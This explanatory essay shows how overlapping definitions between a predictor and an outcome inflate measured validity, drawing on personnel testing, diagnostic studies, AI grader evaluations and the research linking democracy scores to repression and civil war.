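# Shared definitions between predictors and outcomes in measures of safety

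## How a predictor can contain part of the outcome

Researchers usually test a measure by checking whether it predicts an outcome that matters. Employers compare aptitude scores with later job performance, and AI developers compare a model's score on a safety test with the harm the model does in use. A close match counts as evidence for the measure, but that evidence is weaker than it looks when the measure and the outcome overlap in content. For example, if a democracy score counts jailed opponents and researchers use it to predict political imprisonment, part of the match comes from how the two were defined.

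Suppose researchers test whether the x-ray of a broken finger predicts surgery by collecting x-rays and later recording which patients had an operation. Surgeons use the same x-rays, along with MRI scans, the patient's history and a physical examination, to decide whether to operate. Because the x-ray influences the outcome it is supposed to predict, the study will overstate how accurately the x-ray predicts surgery. This example comes from *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a critique of police research that used the same field sobriety test both to predict impairment and to establish it.

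Here the x-ray finding is the predictor, the score or measure used to forecast an outcome or rule it out. Surgery is the outcome, which is what researchers want to forecast, in the form they record it. Psychologists call the outcome the criterion, and medical researchers often call it the reference standard. An operational definition is the written set of rules for turning a concept into a recorded value. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning*, a framework for judging AI evaluations, that an abstract concept such as "trustworthiness" needs such a definition before anyone can measure it. Predictive validity is how well the predictor's values match the outcome's values in cases not used to build the predictor.

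The choice of scoring rules can change a test's predictive validity a good deal, even when the test and the people taking it stay the same. In the 1980s the US Marine Corps scored riflemen on a set of hands-on tasks and compared the results with their scores on a written aptitude test. Aptitude had a correlation of 0.51 with land navigation but only 0.13 with live rifle fire, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. As the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) observes, giving navigation more weight in the total score would raise the aptitude test's apparent validity, and giving shooting more weight would lower it.

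A predictor and an outcome share a definition when their rules or content overlap, so that some facts change both because of how the two measures are defined. An outcome is independent when its rules, recorders and instruments differ from the predictor's.

### Four routes to an inflated match

A predictor most directly contains part of the outcome when the two share content or rules, so that the same facts count toward both. *Prediction models for major adverse cardiovascular events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a review of models for patients who have had blocked heart arteries opened, found five studies that had not kept predictors out of the outcome definition. For instance, the outcome included heart failure, while the predictors included the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, or a blood marker of heart strain. Doctors use both measurements to diagnose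 heart failure, so a bad reading could raise a patient's predicted risk and also help classify that patient as having had the outcome.

This kind of overlap can also favor the test that a predictor is compared with. Procalcitonin is a blood test for sepsis in newborns, and researchers often compare it with another test, such as C-reactive protein. In 10 of the 18 studies that *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed, the comparison test was also part of the diagnosis. This gave it an advantage over procalcitonin, so those studies cannot show which test is better.

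A predictor and an outcome can share a measuring instrument even when their definitions have nothing in common. AI developers often use a grader (also called a judge), a language model that labels another model's output by a written rubric. If the same grader scores a safety test and later scores conversations with real users, and it wrongly labels sarcasm as a threat, that error raises both the predictor and the outcome. The US armed forces had a milder form of this problem. Their aptitude test for recruits and the job knowledge test that sometimes served as the outcome were both written tests. Skill with vocabulary and multiple-choice questions helps on both, and the National Research Council warned that the degree of correlation "may be spurious".

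Across nine Army occupations, a written test of what soldiers had learned in training had an average correlation of 0.61 with a written test of job knowledge and 0.35 with hands-on performance (both averages calculated from the National Research Council's figures). For tank crewmen, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.23. The shared written format cannot explain the whole gap, because knowing how to do a job is different from doing it. Still, a researcher who had only the written outcome would have found the training test much more predictive than one who measured hands-on performance.

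Shared source documents are easier to overlook. Two coders who use different rules and never communicate can still make the same error if they read the same records, because an event missing from the records will be missing from both codings. Dental imaging research has measured this effect unusually well. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of software that detects inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the "correct" answer was a clinician's reading of the same image the software was given. Yet in human cadavers, a single digital x-ray showed only 27% of the disease that tissue samples confirmed, and both the software and the clinician will miss a lesion that the image doesn't show.

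Alkhattab and Bokhary then calculated that a program with a typical sensitivity (the share of true cases that a test flags) of 90% against the clinicians' readings would detect about 26% of the actual disease if it simply reproduced those readings. The 26% applies only to that scenario, and some programs may pick up signs that clinicians miss. They also cite one commercial product family that reached 92.3% against readings of the same images and 47.9% against blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also differed in sample and design, so the choice of outcome may explain only part of that drop.

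Finally, the person who records the outcome may have seen the predictor's score. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision making. Knowing the score may affect the rating as much as the employee's ability does. This is criterion contamination in the narrow sense. Radiologists call it diagnostic review bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* illustrates it with a comparison of ultrasound and vein x-rays by Meadway and colleagues, who did not indicate whether the x-rays were read independently of the ultrasound.

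Hiding the score from the rater prevents it from influencing the rating. As Alkhattab and Bokhary stress, this doesn't help when the score and the rating are based on the same documents, because a clinician who never sees the software's output still looks at an image with the lesion missing.

### The criterion problem in personnel testing

Personnel psychologists ran into these difficulties early, mainly because they validated so many tests. By the middle of the twentieth century, they had produced hundreds of predictive validity studies. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), these studies together began to show that researchers had taken much more care with their predictors than with the outcomes.

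In 1950 Brogden and Taylor classified the ways in which an outcome measure can go wrong. In SIOP's version, an outcome measure is deficient if it omits something relevant and contaminated if it includes something extraneous. It may also have unequal scale units or combine its elements with the wrong weights. The National Research Council applies "contamination" to anything in the outcome measure that is not part of the job, such as a rater's response to someone's appearance, so the term covers much more than a rater having seen a score. It adds that contamination is most serious when the extraneous factor correlates with the predictor. An irrelevant skill that improves results on both the test and the outcome measure can make a poor test look good, while random noise in the outcome makes a good test look worse than it is.

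Some psychologists rejected outside outcomes altogether. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) quote the psychometrician Thurstone, who in 1952 had called the correlation between test and criterion "too coarse" and obsolete as a definition of validity. Gulliksen (1976), in *When High Validity May Indicate a Faulty Criterion*, kept the correlation but questioned the outcome. He observed that test developers usually accepted whatever outcome was available and revised their tests to agree with it. Yet some tests showed high validity when their content and earlier data suggested they should predict poorly, and others showed the reverse. Changing the outcome measure had often corrected the figures. He urged developers to evaluate the outcome whenever they built an aptitude test, particularly if a validity figure seemed too high, too low or too variable.

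The armed forces had a version of this problem for years because they validated their aptitude test against training grades, which came mainly from written tests. The grades were credible, reasonably reliable and available, but dissatisfaction with such outcomes was much of the reason for the hands-on tests of the 1980s.

### What shared content does to a correlation

A little algebra shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the predictor X and the outcome Y are each the sum of two parts:

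X = A + C

Y = B + C

Suppose part A belongs only to the predictor, part B only to the outcome, and part C to both. Each part has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely values spread), and C is unrelated to A and to B. The correlation between A and B is r. A researcher wants to know r because it describes the relationship between the parts that the predictor and outcome don't share.

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For two sums, it equals the total of the covariances between their parts:

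Cov(X, Y) = Cov(A, B) + Cov(A, C) + Cov(C, B) + Cov(C, C)

Cov(A, B) is r, since A and B both have a variance of 1. The two middle terms are zero, because C is unrelated to A and B. Cov(C, C) is the variance of C, which is 1, so the total is r + 1.

To turn a covariance into a correlation, divide it by the standard deviations of X and Y, which are the square roots of their variances. X has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and so does Y. The divisor is √2 × √2 = 2, and therefore:

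correlation of X and Y = (r + 1)/2

If r is 0, the correlation is 0.5, even though A carries no information about B. If r is 0.2, the correlation is 0.6, and five-sixths of that would remain if the separate parts were unrelated. Even an r of −0.2 gives a positive correlation of 0.4. The National Research Council says that an observed correlation of 0.40 between a test and its outcome would not be unusual in practice, so overlap alone can produce a higher correlation than an ordinary test does without overlap.

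When a fair coin is tossed three times, the number of heads in the first two tosses is correlated with the number in the last two, entirely because both counts include the middle toss. MIT's *Covariance and Correlation* (2014), a set of class notes, lists the eight possible sequences and gives a covariance of 1/4. Each count has a variance of 1/2, so the correlation is 0.5.

The inflation depends on how much of each measure is shared. If C has a variance of c instead of 1, the formula becomes (r + c)/(1 + c). When r is 0, the correlation is 0.2 for c = 0.25 and 0.75 for c = 3. A similar effect, called part-whole inflation, arises when test analysts correlate one question with a total score that includes it. Lertap's *Part-whole inflation*, a help page for test-analysis software, says the effect is minimal in long tests but may be noticeable in tests of about 30 questions or fewer. It also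 appears in the Marine Corps data, where live rifle fire had the highest correlation of any task with the total hands-on score, 0.66, partly because it made up a quarter of that total.

The obvious remedy is disaggregation, which means splitting a score or an outcome into its parts to see which of them account for the relationship. In the example above, correlating A with B directly would give the true 0.2, but this requires access to the parts. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviewed studies in traditional Chinese medicine where the appearance of the tongue may have counted towards the diagnosis, and concluded that no statistical adjustment of the pooled results could restore independence between the two.

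Overlap between a predictor and an outcome is sometimes appropriate. A test for typists, for example, should include typing, because it can properly sample the work it measures.

### Held-out data and three similar problems

Machine-learning researchers guard against false accuracy by building a predictor on one set of cases and testing it on another, held-out set. This check doesn't remove the effect of shared content, because the rules add each new case's value of C to both X and Y. If the three coins are tossed another thousand times, the two counts will again correlate at about 0.5. Splitting the data by year or by hospital makes no difference as long as the same rules apply in every split.

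Overfitting is the fault that held-out data can reveal. A model with many adjustable settings may fit accidents in the cases used to build it, and its accuracy falls on new cases because those accidents do not recur. A research team can prevent overfitting and still have its predictors inside its outcome. PROBAST, a checklist for bias in medical prediction studies, covers the two problems separately. *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma* reproduces the checklist, which has one question on overfitting and another that reads "Were predictors excluded from the outcome definition?" A further question covers raters who knew the predictor's values.

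A common cause is harder to distinguish from a shared definition, because the algebra can be identical. Older people tend to have a weaker grip and poorer hearing, so grip strength predicts hearing, and the formula above applies if C is the effect of age. But grip strength is not recorded as part of a hearing test, so an error in measuring one would not change the other. When two measures share a definition, a single entry in the records changes both. Researchers cannot tell these situations apart from the correlation coefficient alone, so they have to compare the two operational definitions. A correlation that comes from a common cause is real and useful for forecasting, but strengthening people's grip will not improve their hearing.

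Forecasters may also use an outcome's past values. A hospital with many infections last year will probably have many this year, and whoever orders the antibiotics should take that into account. Last year's count does not explain why infections occur, but it provides a standard that a useful predictor must beat. This standard, the previous-value baseline, is the forecast that the outcome will stay as it was last time. Suppose that infection counts correlate at 0.9 from one year to the next, and that a hospital risk score is the sum of last year's count and unrelated material of equal variance. The score will correlate with this year's count at 0.9/√2, or about 0.64. That would look respectable in a validation study, but last year's count alone would predict this year's better.

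## Democracy scores and state repression

Political scientists have repeatedly found that democracies jail, torture and kill fewer of their own people than other governments. In a typical study, the predictor is a democracy score and the outcome is a repression score, with one pair of scores for each country in each year (a "country-year"). Hill (2013), in *The Concept of Personal Integrity Rights in Empirical Research*, accepts that the finding is very robust but argues that it is partly circular, because some of the acts that worsen a country's repression score also lower its democracy score by definition.

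### How Polity grades a government

Most democracy scores draw on a definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in 1971. Under his definition, a democracy lets many people take part in choosing leaders and policies, and lets people oppose the government without fear of reprisal.

The Polity score, a widely used measure of democracy, runs from −10 (least democratic) to +10 (most democratic). The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* describes six components, which cover how a country recruits its chief executive, what constrains the executive's authority, and how political competition works.

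The component with the clearest overlap is the competitiveness of participation, which grades how freely people can pursue alternative policies and leaders. Our World in Data's *Competitiveness of political participation score, 2020* reproduces the rules for its five grades. The lowest grade, "Repressed", is for governments that allow no significant opposition outside the ruling party. The government must also have a "demonstrated ability to repress oppositional competition", so a one-party system alone does not qualify. The Polity manual, as Hill quotes it, lists systematic harassment of the opposition, with leaders "killed, jailed, or sent into exile", among the conduct that may place a country in one of the bottom three grades.

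Polity's competition grade and measures of political imprisonment share a definition. If a government jails the leader of the main opposition party, a Polity coder who learns of the arrest has a reason to lower the country's grade, and someone coding political imprisonment has a reason to record more repression.

The overlap is harder to find in the other components. The top grade for competitiveness of executive recruitment requires elections between at least two major parties or candidates, and rigged or unopposed elections can earn the lowest. The rule doesn't mention arrests, though Hill finds it difficult to imagine an unopposed election without repression. Two other components measure whether the chief executive's post is open in principle to all politically active people, and how far other institutions limit the executive's decisions. Hill doesn't quote anything from the rules for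 these two components about the treatment of opponents.

### How two scales record repression

Most researchers measure repression, the outcome, with one of two scales. The Cingranelli-Richards project (CIRI) gives governments a 0, 1 or 2 on each of four abuses: political imprisonment, torture, forced disappearance and extrajudicial killing. A 2 means the least abuse, and the four grades add up to an index from 0 to 8. The Political Terror Scale covers the same abuses with a single grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Hill used CIRI because a single grade can't be broken down by type of abuse.

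Coders for both scales rely on published reports. The Political Terror Scale's *Documentation* lists its sources as the annual reports of Amnesty International, the US State Department and Human Rights Watch. Coders treat each report as accurate and complete, so an abuse that Amnesty never heard about cannot affect the grade based on Amnesty's report. Wood and Gibney (2010), in *The Political Terror Scale (PTS)*, point out that both scales use the same source material. A researcher who gets the same result with each scale has therefore tested it with different coding rules but not with different evidence, and both scales may have missed the same abuses.

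Political imprisonment is the only one of the four abuses that requires coders to decide whether the government is punishing opposition, which Polity's coders also consider when they grade political competition. In Hill's definition, a government violates someone's personal integrity if it uses force without review by legal authorities, punishes an act that should not be punishable, or causes severe harm. Political imprisonment meets the second condition, so a prisoner who had a proper trial and humane treatment still counts if the crime was joining a banned party. Torture, disappearance and summary execution count whatever the government's reason for them.

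A government that outlaws opposition parties and enforces the law does badly on measures of both democracy and repression. Hill compares the claim that political inclusion reduces repression of peaceful dissent with the claim that legalizing drugs reduces drug arrests. Both claims are true, but they explain little about why governments behave as they do.

The repression scales also leave out court-ordered executions, even though they count legal corporal punishment. Hill expects that counting executions would make India, Japan and the United States look worse, and might make the relationship between democracy and repression look weaker. Deciding whether to count them is the same kind of choice the Marine Corps faced when it decided how much weight to give rifle fire.

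### Four kinds of repression, compared

If the shared definition matters, democracy scores should predict political imprisonment better than they predict other abuses. Hill checked this with 3,240 country-years and a method called ordered probit, which is a regression for outcomes that come in ranked grades. It assumes that every country-year has an unobserved level of respect for a right:

level = β × democracy measure + effects of income and population + random noise

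Two cut-off points divide the levels into the grades 0, 1 and 2. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and Hill rescaled each Polity component to run from 0 to 1. The coefficient β is therefore how many standard deviations the level rises from the worst possible score on that component to the best. The last row of the table uses a different measure, by Alvarez and colleagues, which classifies countries as democracies or not by whether they hold competitive elections.

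| Democracy measure | Political imprisonment | Torture | Disappearance | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness of participation | 2.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Competitiveness of executive recruitment | 2.14 | 0.50 | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| Openness of executive recruitment | 2.27 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Executive constraints | 2.24 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Competitive elections (yes or no) | 1.11 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

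If a country with the lowest grade for competitiveness of participation has a 10% chance of the best grade on each form of repression, the coefficients imply that its chance with the highest competitiveness grade, and the same income and population, would be 93% for political imprisonment. The chance would rise to only 31% for torture, 25% for disappearance and 18% for killing. None of the five democracy measures has a statistically significant relationship with killing.

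Hill reads the table as evidence of overlap. He also says that competitiveness of participation has larger coefficients than the other Polity components. This holds for three of the four abuses, but executive constraints have a slightly larger coefficient for disappearance.

He finds a further sign of overlap in the combined CIRI index. About 26% of the country-years have the top grade for competitiveness of participation, and none of these fall into the bottom two of the index's nine categories. Addition alone would produce this result if none of those governments held political prisoners, because a grade of 2 for imprisonment guarantees a total of at least 2, however badly the police treat criminal suspects.

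Just under 93% of the same country-years are in the top three categories, with totals of 6 to 8. Adding the scores together cannot explain this, because even a country with full marks for imprisonment needs at least four of the six points available for torture, disappearance and killing to reach a total of 6. Most governments with highly competitive politics have good records on these other abuses, though their wealth may account for some of this.

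### Rival explanations for the pattern

A shared definition would produce the drop in coefficients from imprisonment to torture, but the drop is too widespread to show, on its own, that the coding rules overlap. Hill and Jones (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, treat executive constraints as largely free of the overlap, yet the coefficient for executive constraints falls from 2.24 for imprisonment to 0.60 for torture. The imprisonment coefficient is 3.7 times the torture coefficient, compared with 3.6 times for competitiveness of participation, the component whose rules mention jailed leaders. For openness of recruitment, which has little to do with how a government treats its opponents, it is 5.7 times. The yes-or-no classification also shows the drop.

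The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much the overlap might matter. If executive constraints are free of overlap, their gap of 1.64 between imprisonment and torture reflects a real difference in democracy's effects. Competitiveness of participation has a gap of 2.00, so overlap would account for the extra 0.36, or about 13% of the 2.78. If democracy instead influences imprisonment no more than it influences torture, overlap would account for the whole 2.00, or 72%. Neither figure is a firm limit. The amount of noise may differ between outcomes, which makes their coefficients hard to compare, and 0.36 is small next to the uncertainty in the estimates.

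Hill could answer that executive constraints show this pattern only because they are correlated with political competition. Countries with strong legislatures and courts usually have competitive politics too, and Hill appears to have tested each component in a separate model. If so, a component whose coding rules don't overlap with repression could still pick up the effect of one whose rules do. Testing both components in the same model would help to settle this. If the coefficient on executive constraints for imprisonment stayed near 2 with competitiveness of participation included, the overlap would be a poor explanation for it.

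Another possibility is that democracy actually restrains political imprisonment more than other abuses. Locking up a well-known opponent is a public act that usually involves a charge and a judge, and newspapers and rival parties can use it to damage the government politically. A police officer who beats a suspect in a cell faces much less scrutiny, and the suspect may have few sympathizers among voters. If so, the coefficients would look much the same even if Polity's coders had never considered an arrest.

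Hill cites data by Conrad, Haglund and Moore that distinguish torture of dissidents from torture of criminals and other groups. Democracy, measured by competitive elections, was more strongly related to the torture of dissidents. Hill expected this, because a government that tortures its opponents is suppressing political competition. But the result could reflect either a shared definition or a real effect of elections, because an elected government may also have more reason to leave its opponents alone than to protect people accused of burglary.

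The small coefficients for killing are not explained by killings being rarer than some other abuses. Rare events usually give imprecise estimates, but for competitiveness of participation, the estimate for killing is no less precise than the one for imprisonment. Their standard errors, calculated by dividing each of Hill's coefficients by its reported z-score, are 0.21 and 0.25. Rarity also does not explain why torture, which is common, has a coefficient so far below the one for imprisonment.

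Poor records are a more serious rival explanation. Governments often torture and kill in secret, while supporters of a jailed politician have good reason to publicize the case. *Democracy and Human Rights* (Landman 2018) credits the political scientist Will Moore with the phrase "the fundamental problem of unobservability" for abuses committed in secret. If the grades for torture and killing contain more error than those for political imprisonment, the coefficients in their models will shrink, because an ordered probit measures every effect relative to the noise. Democracies might even look worse than they are if journalists and lawyers there uncover more of the abuse.

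Democracy could also reduce killings by reducing armed unrest rather than by restraining the government. *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) examined street-level data on protest and repression in Africa. It found that democracies responded no less violently to armed mobs, and concluded that if African democracies use less lethal force, it is because they face fewer such mobs. In a model that also controls for armed unrest, democracy might therefore appear to have little further influence on killing, even where it saves lives.

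### Prediction in cases the model has not seen

Hill makes clear that his regressions, which had only two control variables, were illustrations. Hill and Jones ran a broader test, measuring how much each of 31 possible predictors of repression improved a model's accuracy for the years 1981 to 1999. They argued that researchers had relied too heavily on statistical significance, which a variable can achieve without improving predictions much.

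Their main method was 10-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the data into ten parts, building a model on nine of them, testing it on the tenth, and repeating until each part has served as the test. They ran the whole procedure 1,000 times. They compared each predictor with three baseline models, one of which included the previous year's repression. They also used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data. A random forest can find thresholds and combinations of variables that an ordinary regression would miss.

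Few of the predictors substantially improved accuracy, but some features of domestic legal systems and certain economic and demographic factors performed impressively. Democratic institutions, the most studied predictor, predicted some kinds of repression much more accurately than others. Hill and Jones attribute the difference to overlap between democracy and the kinds of repression it predicted more accurately, both in the concepts and in the coding rules.

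Cross-validation cannot confirm this explanation, because a shared definition applies equally to the cases held back for testing. It does give a better measure of how useful each predictor is. The doubt about executive constraints remains, since some predictors could be more accurate because they reflect stronger restraints on the state.

Hill and Jones consider civil war another affected predictor. Researchers commonly identify civil wars by counting deaths in fighting between a government and an organized opponent. When soldiers shoot villagers and their commanders describe the dead as rebels killed in battle, researchers relying on news reports may add the deaths to the war count. The same shootings also worsen the government's repression score if a human rights group later documents them. Civil war may then look like an excellent predictor of government killing partly because the two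 measures count some of the same deaths. The rest of the relationship could be real, since governments at war have more reason and opportunity to use violence.

A baseline that includes last year's repression is hard to improve on, because repression tends to persist from year to year. It also helps with a problem in Polity's rules. A government can show a "demonstrated ability to repress" through arrests it made years ago, and fear of more arrests may then keep the opposition quiet. This year's low democracy score would then partly record old repression. With last year's repression already in the model, less of that record's predictive power is attributed to Polity.

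However, the baseline does not account for events in the current year. If a government with no political prisoners arrests 50 opposition leaders in March, last year's repression score will not predict the arrests. At the end of the year, Polity's coders lower the competition grade and CIRI's coders lower the imprisonment grade, both because of the arrests. A model that receives the new Polity score will correctly predict the new imprisonment score and easily beat the baseline, but nobody could have used it to warn the opposition in February, because the new Polity score did not exist yet.

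Predicting one score from another for the same year is classification, which has uses such as filling gaps in historical data. Forecasting requires a predictor that was available before the outcome. A fairer test of Polity's ability to forecast repression would use its score from one year to predict repression in the next, and check whether this improved on predictions from the earlier year's repression alone.

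Randomly dividing country-years also makes the task easier than forecasting. If the model has seen a country's repression in 1990 and 1992, it can usually predict 1991 easily. *Democracy and State Repression*, a doctoral dissertation, found that most results in this literature come from differences between countries and few from changes within them, partly because the main variables often vary little within a country. A score may therefore distinguish Norway from North Korea very well but be of little help in predicting which governments will become more repressive next year.

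### Separating the two measures

Researchers have long known about this problem. Hill notes that Poe and Tate, whose 1994 study helped to establish the field, left out rights that seemed too close to democracy but kept political imprisonment. Christian Davenport discussed the circularity at length in a 2007 book and, by Hill's account, concluded that most existing measures of democracy avoid it. Davenport pointed to passages in which Dahl seemed to treat repression and democracy as separate. Dahl argued, for example, that as a political system includes more people, its government becomes less likely to use severe violence against large parts of the population. His examples of such violence included the forced collectivization of Ukraine and the Indonesian massacres of 1965.

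Hill replies that every measure Davenport discusses uses some part of Dahl's definition. By that definition, Indonesia became less democratic when its government killed or imprisoned hundreds of thousands of suspected opponents. Hill also cites Dahl's discussion of the American South, where officials and others used coercion to keep Black citizens out of politics. Dahl concluded that this exclusion made the United States less than fully inclusive. The repression itself therefore lowered the country's level of democracy.

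This answer is persuasive about the concept but less so about the scores, because two concepts can overlap even when coding rules keep their measurements separate. Davenport's claim depends more on the coding manual than on Dahl's intentions. The manual's wording is strong evidence against the claim for competitiveness of participation, but much weaker evidence against it for openness of recruitment and executive constraints, where Hill has less support.

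Landman agrees that measures such as Polity contain some human rights content, and that this makes some of the published analysis spurious. But he objects to Hill's later (2016) claim that respect for personal integrity is a necessary part of democracy. He argues that how far democracy and human rights overlap depends on how democracy is defined. A narrow definition based on elections and parties includes few rights, a liberal one includes civil and political rights, and a social one adds economic and cultural rights.

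His correlations are consistent with this. For 194 countries between 1976 and 2000, Polity's correlation was −0.91 with Freedom House's scale of political rights and −0.85 with its scale of civil liberties. (The signs are negative because high numbers on these rights scales mean worse protection.) Freedom House's checklists include many features of democracy, so correlations this large are unsurprising. Polity's correlation with the Political Terror Scale was −0.36 or −0.41, depending on whether coders had used Amnesty's reports or the State Department's. Its correlation with a separate scale of torture was −0.34.

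The last three figures show that Polity and the repression scales are far from interchangeable, despite their shared content. In 2000, Brazil, India, the Philippines and Colombia all had competitive elections and fairly high Polity scores, but also poor human rights records.

Hill advises researchers who want to remove the overlap, at a minimum, to omit Polity's measures of political competition from any model of repression that counts politically motivated violence. They could alter the outcome instead. The easiest change is to drop political imprisonment from the CIRI index, although the other three components would still include murdered and tortured dissidents. Data that distinguish dissidents from other torture victims allow a cleaner separation. Hill also considers counting every imprisonment as a violation, whatever the reason, but rejects the idea because international law permits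 imprisonment, every country uses it, and the total would still include jailed opponents.

Removing the shared part from either the predictor or the outcome is enough to stop it from inflating the correlation. In the earlier algebra, a true correlation of 0.2 appeared as 0.6 because both measures contained the part C. If researchers remove C from the predictor only, the correlation becomes 0.2/√2, or about 0.14, because C now acts as noise in the outcome. A study that removes the shared part only from its democracy score may therefore slightly understate the true relationship.

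Newer data give researchers more ways to separate the measures. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, publishes its own indicators of repression, based on the judgments of country experts. Cope, Crabtree and Fariss (2019), in *Patterns of disagreement in indicators of state repression*, compared these with similar CIRI indicators and found unexpectedly large disagreements across countries and over time. They advise researchers to think carefully before substituting one for the other. A finding that holds with both V-Dem and CIRI would be more convincing than one that holds with CIRI and the Political Terror Scale, which use the same reports. But if a researcher took both the democracy score and the repression score from V-Dem, the same experts might have rated the predictor and the outcome.

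Fariss had earlier addressed a different fault in the repression scales. Human rights groups have become better at finding abuse and quicker to condemn it, so a government that behaves as it did in 1980 may now receive a worse grade. His method estimates each country's underlying level of repression from many datasets, including CIRI's four grades, and allows the standard for a given grade to change over time. The corrected estimates show respect for human rights gradually improving over recent decades. The correction was not designed to remove the overlap with democracy, and the scores still draw on data about political imprisonment.

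*(When) Do Democracies Repress Less?*, a preliminary draft by Roessler, Old and Zwerschke (2019), paired these scores with a version of Polity from which the political scientist James Vreeland had removed the components that count political violence. Full democracies had lower average repression than other governments throughout the period from 1960 to 2011. The draft also cites Jones and Lupu's *Is There More Violence in the Middle?* (2018), which examined how violence varies between full autocracy and full democracy, as evidence that this difference remains when those components are removed. Overlap with the components therefore cannot explain all of the difference.

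It is less clear whether repression falls when a country becomes a democracy. Roessler and colleagues followed 20 countries that became full democracies and remained so for at least ten years. On average, repression fell immediately, but it rose in some countries, and in most of those it had not returned to its earlier level within ten years. In their statistical analysis, democracy was associated with less repression in relatively rich countries, but with either no reduction or an increase in poor ones.

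## Democracy scores and civil war

Many political scientists have concluded that civil wars start most often in countries that are neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. In *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?*, Hegre, Gates and colleagues (2001) studied the years from 1816 to 1992 and found few civil wars in coherent democracies or harsh autocracies, and the most in the regimes in between. Countries often have such intermediate regimes during upheaval, which is dangerous in itself, but they found a higher risk even after these regimes had had time to settle.

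Fearon and Laitin offered a reason in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003). They used the term "anocracy" for a regime with a Polity score between −5 and 5. A mixture of democratic and autocratic features probably means that rival forces are competing for power and that the state is too weak to stop a rebellion. In a pure autocracy, one person or group usually controls the army and police. If this is right, a dictatorship that gradually becomes democratic has to pass through a dangerous stage.

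### How fighting can move a country to the middle

Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, argued that the middle of the Polity scale looks violent partly because coders put violent countries there. Polity's two components on political participation both have intermediate grades for factional politics. Under the coding rules that Vreeland quotes, factional competition is "intense, hostile, and frequently violent," and extreme factionalism may take the form of rival governments or civil war.

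Polity's point system shows how this affects the total. Five components carry points, and the sixth, the regulation of executive recruitment, carries none.

| Component | Lowest | Highest | Factional politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness of executive recruitment | −2 | +2 | no such grade |
| Openness of executive recruitment | −1 | +1 | no such grade |
| Executive constraints | −3 | +4 | no such grade |
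| Competitiveness of participation | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Regulation of participation | −2 | 0 | 0 or −1 |

Suppose a dictatorship scores −5 on the three executive components and −4 on the two participation components, for a total of −9. Armed factions start fighting, and a coder changes both participation grades to factional. The total rises to −5 or −4, which makes the country an anocracy by Fearon and Laitin's definition, although the same dictator still rules with the same powers.

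Fearon and Laitin's treatment of missing scores adds to the problem. Polity gives no ordinary score to a country whose central authority has completely collapsed, and Fearon and Laitin coded such years as zero, the midpoint of the scale. Because civil war can cause such a collapse, it can also produce a midpoint score.

The usual protection is to lag the predictor, which means taking it from an earlier year than the outcome. Fearon and Laitin did this with another measure, Freedom House's civil liberties score, because its checklist includes "freedom from war and insurgency". But a lag gives little protection if the country was already at war. Fearon and Laitin kept such years in their data because dropping them would have lost 14 wars that began while another was in progress. In those cases, the first war could have influenced the score used to predict the second.

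### Removing the two components

Vreeland removed the two contaminated components, both of which measure participation, and estimated the relationship again. He kept the three components that describe how leaders take office and what limits their power. Under Polity's point system, the reduced score runs from −6 to +7. A militia attack on an opposition rally can no longer change a country's score unless it also affects how leaders are chosen or what they can do.

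With the reduced score, countries in the middle of the scale were no longer associated with civil war. Vreeland concluded that the original finding came from a "less provocative" relationship between political violence and civil war, not from political institutions.

His result is strong evidence that executive institutions alone don't produce the mid-range pattern. It is weaker evidence that violence produces it, because the two components he removed also record whether a government tolerates opposition parties and whether politics has split into hostile camps. A country can be bitterly divided for years with little bloodshed. That division may itself lead to war, and removing the components would erase this effect too. The middle of the reduced scale also contains a different set of countries, so the two analyses don't compare the same regimes.

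### A forecast that uses factionalism on purpose

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues made factionalism central to their model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They worked for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, and wanted to identify countries two years before serious instability began.

The outcome covered civil wars, mass killings by governments, and "adverse regime changes", such as the overthrow of a democracy or the collapse of a state. For each of 117 onsets between 1955 and 2003, the researchers chose three stable countries from the same region for comparison. If a war began in 1969, they compared the countries' conditions in 1967.

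Goldstone and colleagues' model has four predictors: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighboring states, and official discrimination against a minority. For regime type, they replaced the 21-point Polity scale with five categories based on two of its measures, one for executive recruitment and one for the competitiveness of participation. Partial democracies hold competitive elections, but the elections are not fully free and fair or participation is not fully open. They divided these countries by whether Polity graded their politics as factional, which they describe as polarized, uncompromising competition between blocs. Their examples include Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup.

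Each figure in the table is an odds ratio, the odds for a regime type divided by the odds for full autocracy. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Regime type | Civil war | Adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 28.5 | 157.0 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.2 |
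| Full democracy | 1.7 (not significant) | 3.5 (not significant) |

If a full autocracy has a 0.5% chance of a civil war starting two years later, the ratio of 28.5 implies a chance of about 12.5% for an otherwise similar partial democracy with factionalism. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 37%.

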